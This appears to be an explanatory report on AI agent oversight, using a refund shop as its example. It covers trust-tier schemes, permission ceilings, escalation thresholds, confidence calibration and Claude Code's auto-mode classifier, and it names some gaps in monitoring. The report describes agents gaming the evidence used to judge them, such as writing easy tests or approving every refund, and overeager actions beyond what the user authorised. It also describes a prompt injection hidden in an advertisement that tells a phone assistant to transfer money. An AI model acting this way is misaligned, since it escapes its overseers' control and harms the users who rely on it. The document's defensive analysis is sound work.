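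| Tier | Permissions | Promoted into it at | Demoted from it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | Read and list only | (all agents start here) | – |
| T2: Supervised | Can also write; a person approves high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
| T3: Trusted | Can execute and modify; staff review anomalies | 76 | 71 |
| T4: Autonomous | Full access; staff audit afterwards | 96 | 91 |

The agent moves up only if it stays above the promotion threshold for an entire window. It moves down immediately if its safety score drops below a separate floor or the system detects an injected instruction. AWS also caps the safety score based on how often people reject the agent's proposals, so a 30% rejection rate limits it to 70.

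Even a perfect record over 50 actions is consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%. If each promotion required a new window of 50 actions, the refund agent could still go from T1 to T4 in 150 actions, less than half a day's work. The early evidence may also not be relevant, because a T1 agent can only read and list, so it can earn its first promotion without ever having issued a refund.

The weights also allow a surprisingly inaccurate agent to keep full access. Suppose the refund agent scores 100 on everything except accuracy. It can enter T4 with an accuracy of 84%, because

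0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 100 = 96

The agent then keeps T4 until its accuracy falls to 64%, which gives a score of 91. By then it is issuing 144 wrong refunds a day, at a cost of $11,520. Some wrong refunds would probably lower the compliance or safety score too, so the demotion might come earlier. But the shop shouldn't depend on that, and a separate minimum for accuracy would solve the problem.

The strongest part of the design is that it enforces the tiers outside the agent's own process, so an attacker who persuades the model to ignore its instructions still can't get a forbidden call through. Some fast checks run inside the process, but AWS doesn't rely on them alone. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against rules written in a policy language called Cedar. It refuses any call that a rule forbids, even if another rule permits it, and any call that no rule permits.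 At T1, one rule forbids all tools that write, execute or delete. Promotion removes that rule and demotion restores it. The gateway also hides tools that the agent's tier can't use.

Under the AWS rule, when one agent passes work to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies. Suppose a T2 agent asks a T4 agent to delete some customer records. The gateway treats the request as T2. Otherwise, the T2 agent could get around its limits by asking the T4 agent for help. Microsoft's toolkit similarly lets an agent pass on only permissions it already holds.

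AWS offers the weights and boundaries as a starting template for customers. It reports no results from agents managed this way, so its account doesn't show whether the tiers reduce harm or whether 71 is a better boundary than 60.

### TRAP, a rule with measured behaviour

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, measured what a rule of this kind does in a simulation. Their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy, or TRAP, takes three numbers between 0 and 1 at each interval and combines them in a readiness score:

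readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Five boundaries, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide readiness into six levels, from 0 to 5. The agent starts at the level that matches its readiness. After that, TRAP applies the first of these rules that fits:

- If readiness has dropped by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent falls to the level that matches its new readiness, unless it is already lower.
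- If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, TRAP counts one qualifying observation. After three in a row, the agent rises one level and the count starts again.
- Otherwise, the agent keeps its level and the count returns to zero.

Here is an example with invented values. The agent starts at level 2, whose upper boundary is 0.50, so it needs three readings of at least 0.55 to be promoted:

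| Interval | Trust | Stability | Risk | Readiness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.48 | Starts at level 2 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 | One qualifying observation |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.57 | Two |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.57 | Three, so it rises to level 3 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.26 | Drop of 0.31, so it falls to level 1 |

No agent can reach level 5 with these settings. Promotion to that level requires a readiness of 0.85, but an agent with perfect trust, perfect stability and no risk reaches only 0.80.

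Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with four other policies on the same 100 simulated records, each 100 intervals long. Conditions were steady until interval 40, when trust and stability fell and risk rose. All three began to recover at interval 60. The most useful comparison is with a symmetric policy, which needs three observations in a row to move an agent up or down one level.

When the decline was sudden, TRAP lowered the agent's level immediately in all 100 records. The symmetric policy usually made its first demotion two intervals later. Shihab and colleagues also counted excess authority, the number of intervals during the 20-interval decline in which the agent's level was higher than its readiness justified. The average was 0.81 intervals with TRAP and 9.79 with the symmetric policy.

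TRAP also made its first promotion sooner than the symmetric policy after conditions began to improve, taking 10.7 intervals on average compared with 17.1. The difference came from about a third of the records, and the two policies tied in the rest. They share the same promotion rule, so TRAP was probably faster because it had demoted the agent further in those records, which made the next level up easier to reach. Early promotion isn't clearly a benefit, since 56% of TRAP's promotions after interval 60 came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48% of the symmetric policy's.

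### Why TRAP fails when the decline is gradual

Shihab and colleagues then spread the same total decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. These are the average numbers of intervals with excess authority, out of 20:

| Policy | Sudden | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level never changes | 19.85 | 19.05 | 17.89 | 15.41 |
| Symmetric | 9.79 | 10.12 | 10.28 | 9.85 |
| TRAP | 0.81 | 18.92 | 18.15 | 15.89 |

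TRAP went from the best of the three to about as bad as never changing the agent's level. It lowered the level in only four of the 100 records with a five-interval decline and in none with a longer decline. The figures are lower for the longest decline only because readiness takes longer to fall below the agent's level.

This happens because TRAP responds to how fast readiness falls, without checking how low it is. Suppose the agent in the worked example declines to the same final values in four equal steps. Its readiness goes from 0.57 to 0.49, 0.42, 0.34 and 0.26. Each drop is just under 0.08, so the agent stays at level 3, although its readiness now matches level 1. Eight drops of just under 0.10 could take the agent to no trust, no stability and maximum risk without a demotion.

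A more sensitive threshold wouldn't solve this. In the 20-interval decline, readiness fell by about 0.015 per interval, but random changes in risk could move it by up to 0.03 between intervals even in stable conditions. A threshold low enough to catch the slow decline would also constantly demote healthy agents.

The refund shop would have this problem even with a sudden failure. If trust is the agent's success rate and nothing else changes, the rate must fall by more than 20 percentage points in one interval to trigger a demotion. A jump in errors from 2% to 6% lowers readiness by only 0.02. A trust score that includes past results makes the problem worse, because it turns a sudden change into a gradual one. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, if all ten of a day's audits found wrong refunds, trust would fall by about 0.09 and readiness by less than 0.05, so the agent would keep its level.

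TRAP could add a second condition based on how low readiness is, such as demoting an agent after three readings in a row that are more than 0.05 below the bottom of its current level. In the four-step decline, the last three readings are below 0.45, so the agent would lose level 3 at the fourth step. Shihab and colleagues suggest a fallback of this kind but haven't tested it. Moving the agent down one level at a time, as the symmetric policy does, might only cut the excess authority to about ten intervals. Dropping it straight to the level that matches its readiness should work faster, but could also cause more unnecessary demotions.

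All these results come from synthetic signals with one random seed. Shihab and colleagues ran no agent, and the levels had no actual permissions attached. They also measured excess authority against TRAP's own readiness formula, so the figures measure how closely each policy follows that formula, not how much harm it prevents. The failure in gradual declines is still a solid finding because it follows directly from the rule.

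### The same condition at different levels

Any gap between the promotion and demotion thresholds makes an agent's authority depend on its history. In the AWS design, an agent in T3 whose score drops to 73 stays in T3, because demotion requires a fall to 71. An agent that climbs to 73 from below stays in T2, because promotion requires 76. Two agents with the same score can therefore have different permissions for as long as they both stay around 73.

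TRAP has no lower threshold to limit this effect. In an earlier study, members of the same team built pairs of agent histories that ended in identical conditions. In one case, trust was 0.68, stability 0.76 and risk 0.16, which gives a readiness of 0.536. One agent reached these conditions at level 0 and the other at level 3, and both kept their levels. The two agents' levels differed by three in all 50 conditions the study tried.

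Part of that difference would disappear if conditions stayed the same. The lower agent's readiness is high enough for promotion to level 1 and then to level 2, which would take six intervals, but level 3 requires a readiness of 0.55. One agent would therefore stay at level 2 and the other at level 3 indefinitely, although nothing in their current behaviour would explain the difference.

It is reasonable for an agent's level to depend partly on its history, since a long good record provides evidence that a single score doesn't. But a person who sees "level 3" on a dashboard may think it describes the agent's current performance. The shop could show the current score next to the level, along with the date when the agent last met the promotion standard. It could also require agents to meet that standard again every few months, so that no agent keeps its level only because nothing has triggered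 a demotion.

### A ceiling that no score can raise

Because an agent can hold more authority than it deserves, the operator also needs a limit that doesn't depend on the score. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose fixing a ceiling when a person first authorises the agent. Below the ceiling, the agent can lose authority at any time and gain it with enough evidence. Whatever the system proposes, the agent's actual permissions are

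active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means the agent gets only what is in both sets. If the shop's ceiling is refunds of $200, an agent with a perfect record still can't get a limit of $500 or permission to delete the customer database. Only a new authorisation from a person can change the ceiling.

Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling if an external monitor that the agent can't control checks every protected action and correctly identifies each action's effects. These conditions are demanding, and the paper is formal and reports no measurements.

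The authorisation also lists which changes to the agent leave it valid. If the shop authorised the agent with one model and the supplier switches to another, the permission may lapse, even if the next refund is only for $5. A new stage of the task can have the same effect. An agent with permission to edit and test code shouldn't automatically be allowed to release that code to customers, even if its model and tools are the same.

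Some published designs have no such ceiling by default. In Microsoft's toolkit, an agent with a score of 900 or more can modify policies, which could include the rules that limit it. The top level in Malik's system lets an agent refine its own procedures, so its record then partly reflects procedures it no longer uses. By contrast, *The Agentic Company OS* doesn't allow any language-model agent to edit the file entries that set trust levels.

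A ceiling matters most when the agent can influence the evidence used to judge it. A coding agent that writes its own tests can make them easy to pass, and the refund agent could keep complaints down by approving every request. Zhang and Zhang conclude that the operator should then assume the agent may reach the ceiling, whatever the promotion rules require. The shop should therefore base the ceiling on how much it could afford to lose. If the only limit were $200 per refund, an agent under an attacker's control could issue 400 refunds in a day and cost the shop $80,000, so the ceiling should also limit the daily total.

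## Deciding when the agent should ask a person

An authority level defines what an agent may do without asking, but some permitted actions are still worth checking. The refund agent may be allowed to pay up to $200, but the shop may still want a person to look at an unusual $60 request. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how much it costs, how much a mistake would cost and how likely the agent is to be right.

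### The cost threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is right, *c* the cost of a review and *w* the cost of a wrong action. Letting the agent act costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Escalating costs *c*, if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Escalation is therefore cheaper when *c* < (1 − *p*)*w*, or

*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

For a refund, the threshold is 1 − 4/80 = 0.95. If wrongly deleting a customer's account costs $4,000, the threshold for a deletion is 1 − 4/4,000 = 0.999. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the estimates of *p* are calibrated.

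The probability has to be specific to each action, since an operator who used the average of 0.98 for every refund would never escalate one. Suppose 20 of the 100 disputed refunds each day come without proof of purchase, and the agent gets 15% of those wrong. Reviewing these 20 costs $80 and prevents three mistakes that would have cost $240. The other 80 disputed refunds contain only two mistakes, so reviewing them would cost $320 to save $160.

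Overconfidence makes the agent act in cases where it should ask a person. If it overestimates *p* by three percentage points, it will issue refunds when the true probability is as low as 0.92. The expected loss is then $6.40, while a review would cost $4. With the same bias, it would delete an account at a true probability of 0.969, for an expected loss of $124. Showing that deletions go wrong less than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 checked deletions with no errors, so a fixed rule for irreversible actions is more practical than an estimate of *p*.

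Reviews also cost more when reviewers are busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of waiting to the cost of the review, including the delay that each new case causes for later ones. If a backlog added $4 per refund, the shop's threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.90. In the paper's experiments with medical questions, allowing for the queue made no difference while the experts kept up, but reduced costs once cases piled up.

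### When the reviewer misses mistakes

Suppose reviewers catch a share *h* of wrong actions and never reject a correct one. Escalating now costs *c* plus the loss from the mistakes they miss, (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*w*. Escalation is cheaper than acting when

*p* < 1 − *c*/(*hw*)

With *h* = 0.6, the refund threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.92. If the reviewers also refused 5% of good refunds, and each refusal cost $20 in lost business, the threshold would fall to about 0.90.

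A lower threshold lets more refunds go out unchecked, but it doesn't make any of them safer. A refund with a 7% chance of being wrong still has an expected loss of $5.60. The shop stops reviewing it only because a $4 review now prevents less of that loss. If reviewers caught fewer than 5% of mistakes, no refund would be worth reviewing, however doubtful it was.

With a poor reviewer, blocking the action may therefore be better than either acting or escalating. Here are the expected costs when the agent is 90% likely to be right and wrongly refusing a legitimate request costs $20:

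| Choice | Refund ($80 if wrong) | Account deletion ($4,000 if wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent act | $8.00 | $400 |
| Escalate to a perfect reviewer | $4.00 | $4 |
| Escalate to a reviewer who catches 60% | $7.20 | $164 |
| Block | $18.00 | $18 |

With the weaker reviewer, escalation is still the cheapest choice for the refund, but only by a small margin. For the deletion, if the shop compared only acting and escalating, it would escalate to that reviewer at an expected cost of $164, when it could refuse for $18. The operator needs to measure *h* to make this choice, for example by using planted cases.

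### How language models decide for themselves

Many agents have no explicit threshold, and the model decides whether to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on four kinds of decision, using records of what people had done. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. A fifth kind of decision, about whom a self-driving car should save, served as a robustness check.

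Each model first made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt included a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the hint, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half its cases. They call this its implicit threshold. The last column below converts it into a cost ratio using the formula 1 − *c*/*w*:

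| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | – |

For the last two models, the fitted line stayed above 50% even at perfect accuracy. The prompts behind these figures gave no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a mistake at the refund shop costs as much as 20 reviews, so the first six models would all act too readily there. Caution also didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

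DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated without them. This measure is indirect, because a model might escalate for reasons other than doubt. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 on some toxic comments.

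The next experiment told two of the models that a mistake cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the correct threshold at 75%. These are the shares of cases in which each model made the right choice between acting and escalating:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
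| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases on every dataset, including the film choices, which it had not been trained on.

However, the training taught the model to do a sum that a line of ordinary code could do just as well. Without the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used that instead. Its overall score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when a mistake cost four times as much as escalating. A real refund request rarely comes with a reliable figure for how often the agent gets such cases right.

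### Where the probability comes from

An operator can ask the agent how likely its work is to be correct, but the answers are often far too high. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents were overconfident, even when a second copy of the model reviewed the finished work. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches a 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 42 to 30 percentage points.

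Recalibration, which adjusts the stated figures to match recorded outcomes, reduced that gap to 0.01. But it didn't help tell good patches from bad ones, because this kind of recalibration doesn't change how the patches are ranked. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful patch has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. For GPT-5.2-Codex it was 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

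Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during 97% of tasks, so an operator who escalated whenever it fell would have escalated almost every task. The drop was also nearly the same size whether the model went on to succeed or fail.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models learn from failure. It offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that the model could complete about half. A model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts by the fifth one and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost nothing.

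Reliable estimates for each step of a long task don't give a reliable estimate for the whole task. If a refund takes ten steps, each 98% likely to be right, and any mistake spoils the result, the refund succeeds 82% of the time when mistakes are independent, but 98% of the time when they all fall on the same refunds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that agents often retry a failed step, in which case the failure may not affect the result.

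It is therefore better to estimate directly whether the whole task will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model by comparing its confidence at each step with whether the whole task succeeded. This training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 in ALFWorld, a simulated environment, without reducing the success rate. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead fits a simple statistical model to the full record of a run, including how confidence changes from step to step. Both methods need runs with known outcomes, which are expensive to collect.

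### Combining several signals

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, predicted errors in content moderation from three kinds of signal:

- the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers;
- the confidence it stated;
- whether it answered "inconclusive", either because evidence was missing or because the policy didn't cover the case.

Bachar and colleagues trained a linear model on labelled examples to turn these signals into a probability that the answer was right. On a set of English texts, this raised the AUROC for GPT-4o mini from 0.84 with the best single signal to 0.93. Escalations fell from 331 to 148, out of about 900 cases. They report that the cost fell from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for trusting every answer.

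The $38 is too low to be the full cost, because the 148 reviews alone would cost $80. Reviewing nothing costs $127, or about 85 cents for each of the 150 errors in the test. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the loss per error, or 54 cents. Their formula leaves out the loss from each error a reviewer catches and then subtracts that loss again as a saving. Without the double counting, the total would be roughly $120, which is much lower than the best single signal's total of over $200 but hardly lower than the cost of reviewing nothing.

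The saving is small because a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, so escalation is worthwhile only if the answer has less than a 36% chance of being right. At the refund shop, a review costs 5% as much as a mistake, so a similar ability to pick out errors would be worth far more.

Results were mixed on a second dataset of short videos in 12 languages. For three of the nine models, the combined method did no better on cost than the best single signal. Removing any of the three kinds of signal generally raised costs, and the answer probabilities usually mattered most. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident without making their confidence more accurate, so Bachar and colleagues left it out. Reasoning helped the models in *Act or Escalate?* apply the costs, but those models already had a probability to use.

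An operator can also use the two kinds of "inconclusive" answer to decide what to do next. If a refund request lacks a receipt, somebody can ask the customer for one. If the refund policy doesn't mention gift cards, a reviewer can settle today's case, but the shop also needs to change the policy.

A system like this needs fresh labels, but it stops getting them for any kind of answer it rates as reliable. If that rating comes from a few lucky results, the mistake persists because nobody checks the later answers. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by grouping answers by confidence, measured for example by how many repeated attempts agree, and using a cautious lower bound on the success rate at each level. A level with few reviews has a low bound, so its cases keep going to the experts.

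With the shop's costs and a month of 12,000 refunds, the formula would require 227 correct refunds in a row at one confidence level before letting the next one through, assuming no backlog. That would cost $908 per level. The method also assumes that experts are always right. The shop's random audits also provide labels for trusted refunds, so it could use a less cautious bound.

### Handing the task over partway through

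A reviewer checks the agent's proposal, but an operator can also have someone else redo the task. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses this for a weak model that can pass its work to a stronger one at any step. The stronger model is right with probability *q*. Handing over costs *c*, a wrong answer costs *w*, and each of the *n* remaining steps costs *k*. The expected cost of handing over is *c* + (1 − *q*)*w*, while carrying on to the end costs *nk* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Handing over is cheaper when

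*p* < *q* − *c*/*w* + *nk*/*w*

If a specialist at the shop gets 96% of refunds right, the threshold is 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91, ignoring the tiny cost of the remaining steps. If the agent is 97% likely to get a refund right, the specialist is more likely to get it wrong than the agent is, so escalating it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the specialist worked for free.

This simple rule can hand over too early because it doesn't account for what the next few steps might reveal. In Shaikh's simulation, the weak model was right 60% of the time and the strong one 90%. The threshold at the first of 40 steps was 0.83, so the rule handed over 62% of tasks almost at once. A rule that accounted for the value of waiting handed over 40% in total, raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0% and cost less. A constant threshold tuned for the purpose reached 95.8% at the same cost, so the more complicated calculation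 added little.

The simulation was much more sensitive to errors that looked like successes. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing tasks the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also asked for help less often, on 37% of tasks instead of 47%.

Shaikh then tested a constant threshold on 257 short programming tasks with two real models. The smaller one solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. Handing over to the larger model partway through a task raised accuracy to about 75% and generated 30% less text than waiting for the smaller model to finish before deciding. The 30% figure overstates the saving in money if the larger model's text costs more. The larger model failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one had failed, so *q* was lower on the tasks that needed help.

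The estimate improved as the work went on, with its AUROC rising from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end. A few more steps by the agent cost almost nothing compared with $4 for a human review. The shop should therefore usually wait to ask for a review until just before the money goes out, as long as the earlier steps are easy to undo.

### Starting from the trust score

A trust score can supply the starting value of *p*, and signals about the particular action then raise or lower it. Shaikh's method does this with odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The agent gets 95% of disputed refunds right, so its odds are 19 to 1, and 99% of routine refunds right, so its odds are 99 to 1.

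Suppose the name on the card doesn't match the customer's account, and this is four times as common among wrong refunds as among correct ones. Both odds are then divided by four:

| Kind of refund | Trust score | Odds before | Odds after | *p* | Decision at a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 0.95 | 19 | 4.75 | 0.83 | Escalate |
| Routine | 0.99 | 99 | 24.75 | 0.96 | Act |

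The same warning sign leads to different decisions because the agent has a better record with routine refunds. If all refunds shared a single score of 0.98, the result would be 0.92 in both cases, and both would go to a person.

This works only with a calibrated score, so the shop can't use AgentCap's score or the fixed-step ones. For a new agent, the shop should start from the lower bound. With a uniform prior, the 5% lower bound reaches 0.95 after 58 clean checks, so until then the shop would escalate every refund with no signals in its favour.

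The calculation also treats signals as independent once you know whether the action is right. A mismatched name and a mismatched address often have the same cause, such as a recent marriage and move, so dividing the odds once for each would count the same evidence twice.

### What confidence can't settle

Sometimes the agent knows how to do something but lacks permission to do it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files. Moving a thumbnail to the trash is a reasonable way to do that, but permanently deleting it may need the user's approval, even if the agent is certain it has the right file.

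Pochampally tested ten models on when to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Every model asked the user less often when it had to carry out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Changing only the format of the question changed one model's rate of acting by 52.5 percentage points. An operator who asks a model "Would you check with me first?" may therefore get a misleading answer.

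Three of the models were also tested with explicit written rules and followed them with a balanced accuracy of at least 97.3%. So the shop would do better to write "ask before refunding a gift card" than to tell the agent to use its judgement. The shop can enforce the most important rules outside the model.

How often an agent asks questions doesn't show whether they are useful. For example, The Decoder reports only that Claude Code stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides necessary information from an agent, then measures the share of its questions that are relevant and the share of the gaps in its information that they fill. An agent that asks four questions, three of them relevant, and fills three of six gaps scores 0.75 and 0.5. The benchmark combines these into a single score, 0.6, that gives them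 equal weight. For the refund agent, an unnecessary question costs $4 and a missed one can cost $80, so the shop should look at the two scores separately.

The agent's confidence is least useful when an attacker has influenced the agent. A forged receipt that convinces the agent to pay a refund also makes it more confident that paying is right. Recalibrating its confidence on past refunds won't correct this if those receipts were genuine.

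## Setting triggers that do not rely on the agent's judgement

An agent won't ask for help if an attacker has fooled it or if it hasn't detected its own mistake. The operator therefore also needs triggers that don't depend on the agent's judgement, and the refund shop could use four kinds. A fixed rule sends every refund over $200 to a person. A classifier, a separate model, checks each proposed refund and flags any that doesn't fit the order or the refund policy. A sequence trigger fires when one customer gets a third refund in a month, even if each refund looks fine alone. A count trigger stops the agent after three failed payments in a row.

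### Fixed rules

Fixed rules suit actions that are irreversible, costly or outside the agent's job, because the operator can list these in advance and ordinary software can enforce the rules. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system in which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before changing anything else in the user's home directory, partly because one of those files could control the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a workflow.

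The software that the agent uses can also enforce the rule. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers switched off a filter that normally hid forbidden actions from the agent. The agent then proposed an invoice that the user had no right to create. The business application refused it because it checks the user's rights, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

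Most fixed rules match words or locations rather than meaning, which causes false alarms. *SafeClaw-R* (2026), a safety system for AI assistants, wrongly stopped 7 of 205 safe actions in Google Workspace, or 3.4%. Its rules about drafts also caught requests to discard them, which is safer than sending them. Adding a second check on the verb removed many of these errors. At the refund shop, the same false alarm rate would mean about 13 unnecessary reviews a day, costing $53.

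Many sensible rules can't take this form. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language. It used an automatic classifier to estimate that the product's built-in permission rules could enforce 16.6% of them, but a comparison with human labels suggested that the true share was lower. Permission rules can't enforce "never commit secrets", for example, because they don't inspect what a file contains. Similarly, the shop can easily enforce a $200 limit, but "don't refund worn shoes" requires a person or a model to look at the photos.

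### Measuring how risky an action is

An operator with dozens of tools needs a consistent way to decide which actions need a strict rule. *SoK* scores each action on the confidentiality of the data involved, how hard the action is to undo (irreversibility) and how far its effects spread (scope), then uses the highest of the three scores.

*SoK* doesn't compare the maximum with an average, but some invented scores for the refund agent show why the maximum is better:

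| Action | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Scope | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 to the original card | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| Change a customer's address | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Permanently delete a customer's account | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.9 |

The average ranks deleting an account as less risky than changing an address, even though having little confidential data in an account doesn't make it any easier to restore. The maximum has drawbacks too. It treats an action that is dangerous in one way the same as an action that is dangerous in all three, and a single inflated score is enough to cause an unnecessary review.

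*SoK* then divides a trust level by the risk. The system runs the action if the ratio is high, asks a person to decide if it is in the middle, and blocks the action if it is low. One of the paper's examples treats 1.2 as the safe ratio. With that setting, no action with a risk above 0.83 can run without a person's approval, because even the maximum trust level of 1 gives a ratio below 1.2. This would protect the customer accounts, but if somebody lowered the required ratio to 1, an agent with a trust level of 0.9 could delete them on its own.

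In the paper's other example, hidden text in an advertisement instructs a phone assistant to transfer money, and the ratio is 0.027. Under the paper's own rule, a ratio that low should mean an automatic block, but the phone instead asks the user to confirm the transfer, so a user who taps "yes" without reading loses the money. The scores in both examples are illustrative, and *SoK* doesn't test the method.

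### Claude Code's auto mode

A classifier can apply rules that depend on meaning. Claude Code originally asked the user before running commands or changing files, but in auto mode a classifier makes most of those decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version in unusual detail.

Many actions skip the classifier:

- using tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files;
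- actions that the user's settings always allow, although auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any shell command;
- editing files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those edits through version control.

The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It has more than 20 default blocking rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.

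The check works in two stages. First, a model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. Actions it doesn't flag go ahead. When it flags one, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic rarely has to run the longer reasoning.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, which are meant to help but go beyond what the user authorised. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

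The refund shop can't copy this exactly, because its customers may lie in their messages. Its classifier should compare each refund with the order record and the refund policy, without relying on the customer's story or the agent's summary of it.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands over to the user. In the first version, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code still refuses the blocked action in such a run but lets the agent keep working. An operator who runs agents unattended therefore can't rely on these limits to stop them.

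### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic measured false alarms on tool calls made by its own employees' agents. It measured misses on real overeager actions and on synthetic attempts to send data outside:

| | False alarms (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

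The second stage looks only at what the first stage flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It cut false alarms from about 850 to 40, but misses among the 52 overeager actions rose from three or four to about nine. With so few actions, nine misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions because an employee refused them or somebody flagged them later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

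The second stage is worth using if the human reviews it avoids would cost more than the extra dangerous actions it lets through. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and every block leads to a $4 review. Per 10,000 actions, the second stage saves about $3,240 in reviews and lets through about one more dangerous action, so it is worth using if a missed dangerous action costs less than about $3,100. For actions that could cost more, such as deleting the customer database, the shop should use the first stage's stricter answer or a fixed rule.

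In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

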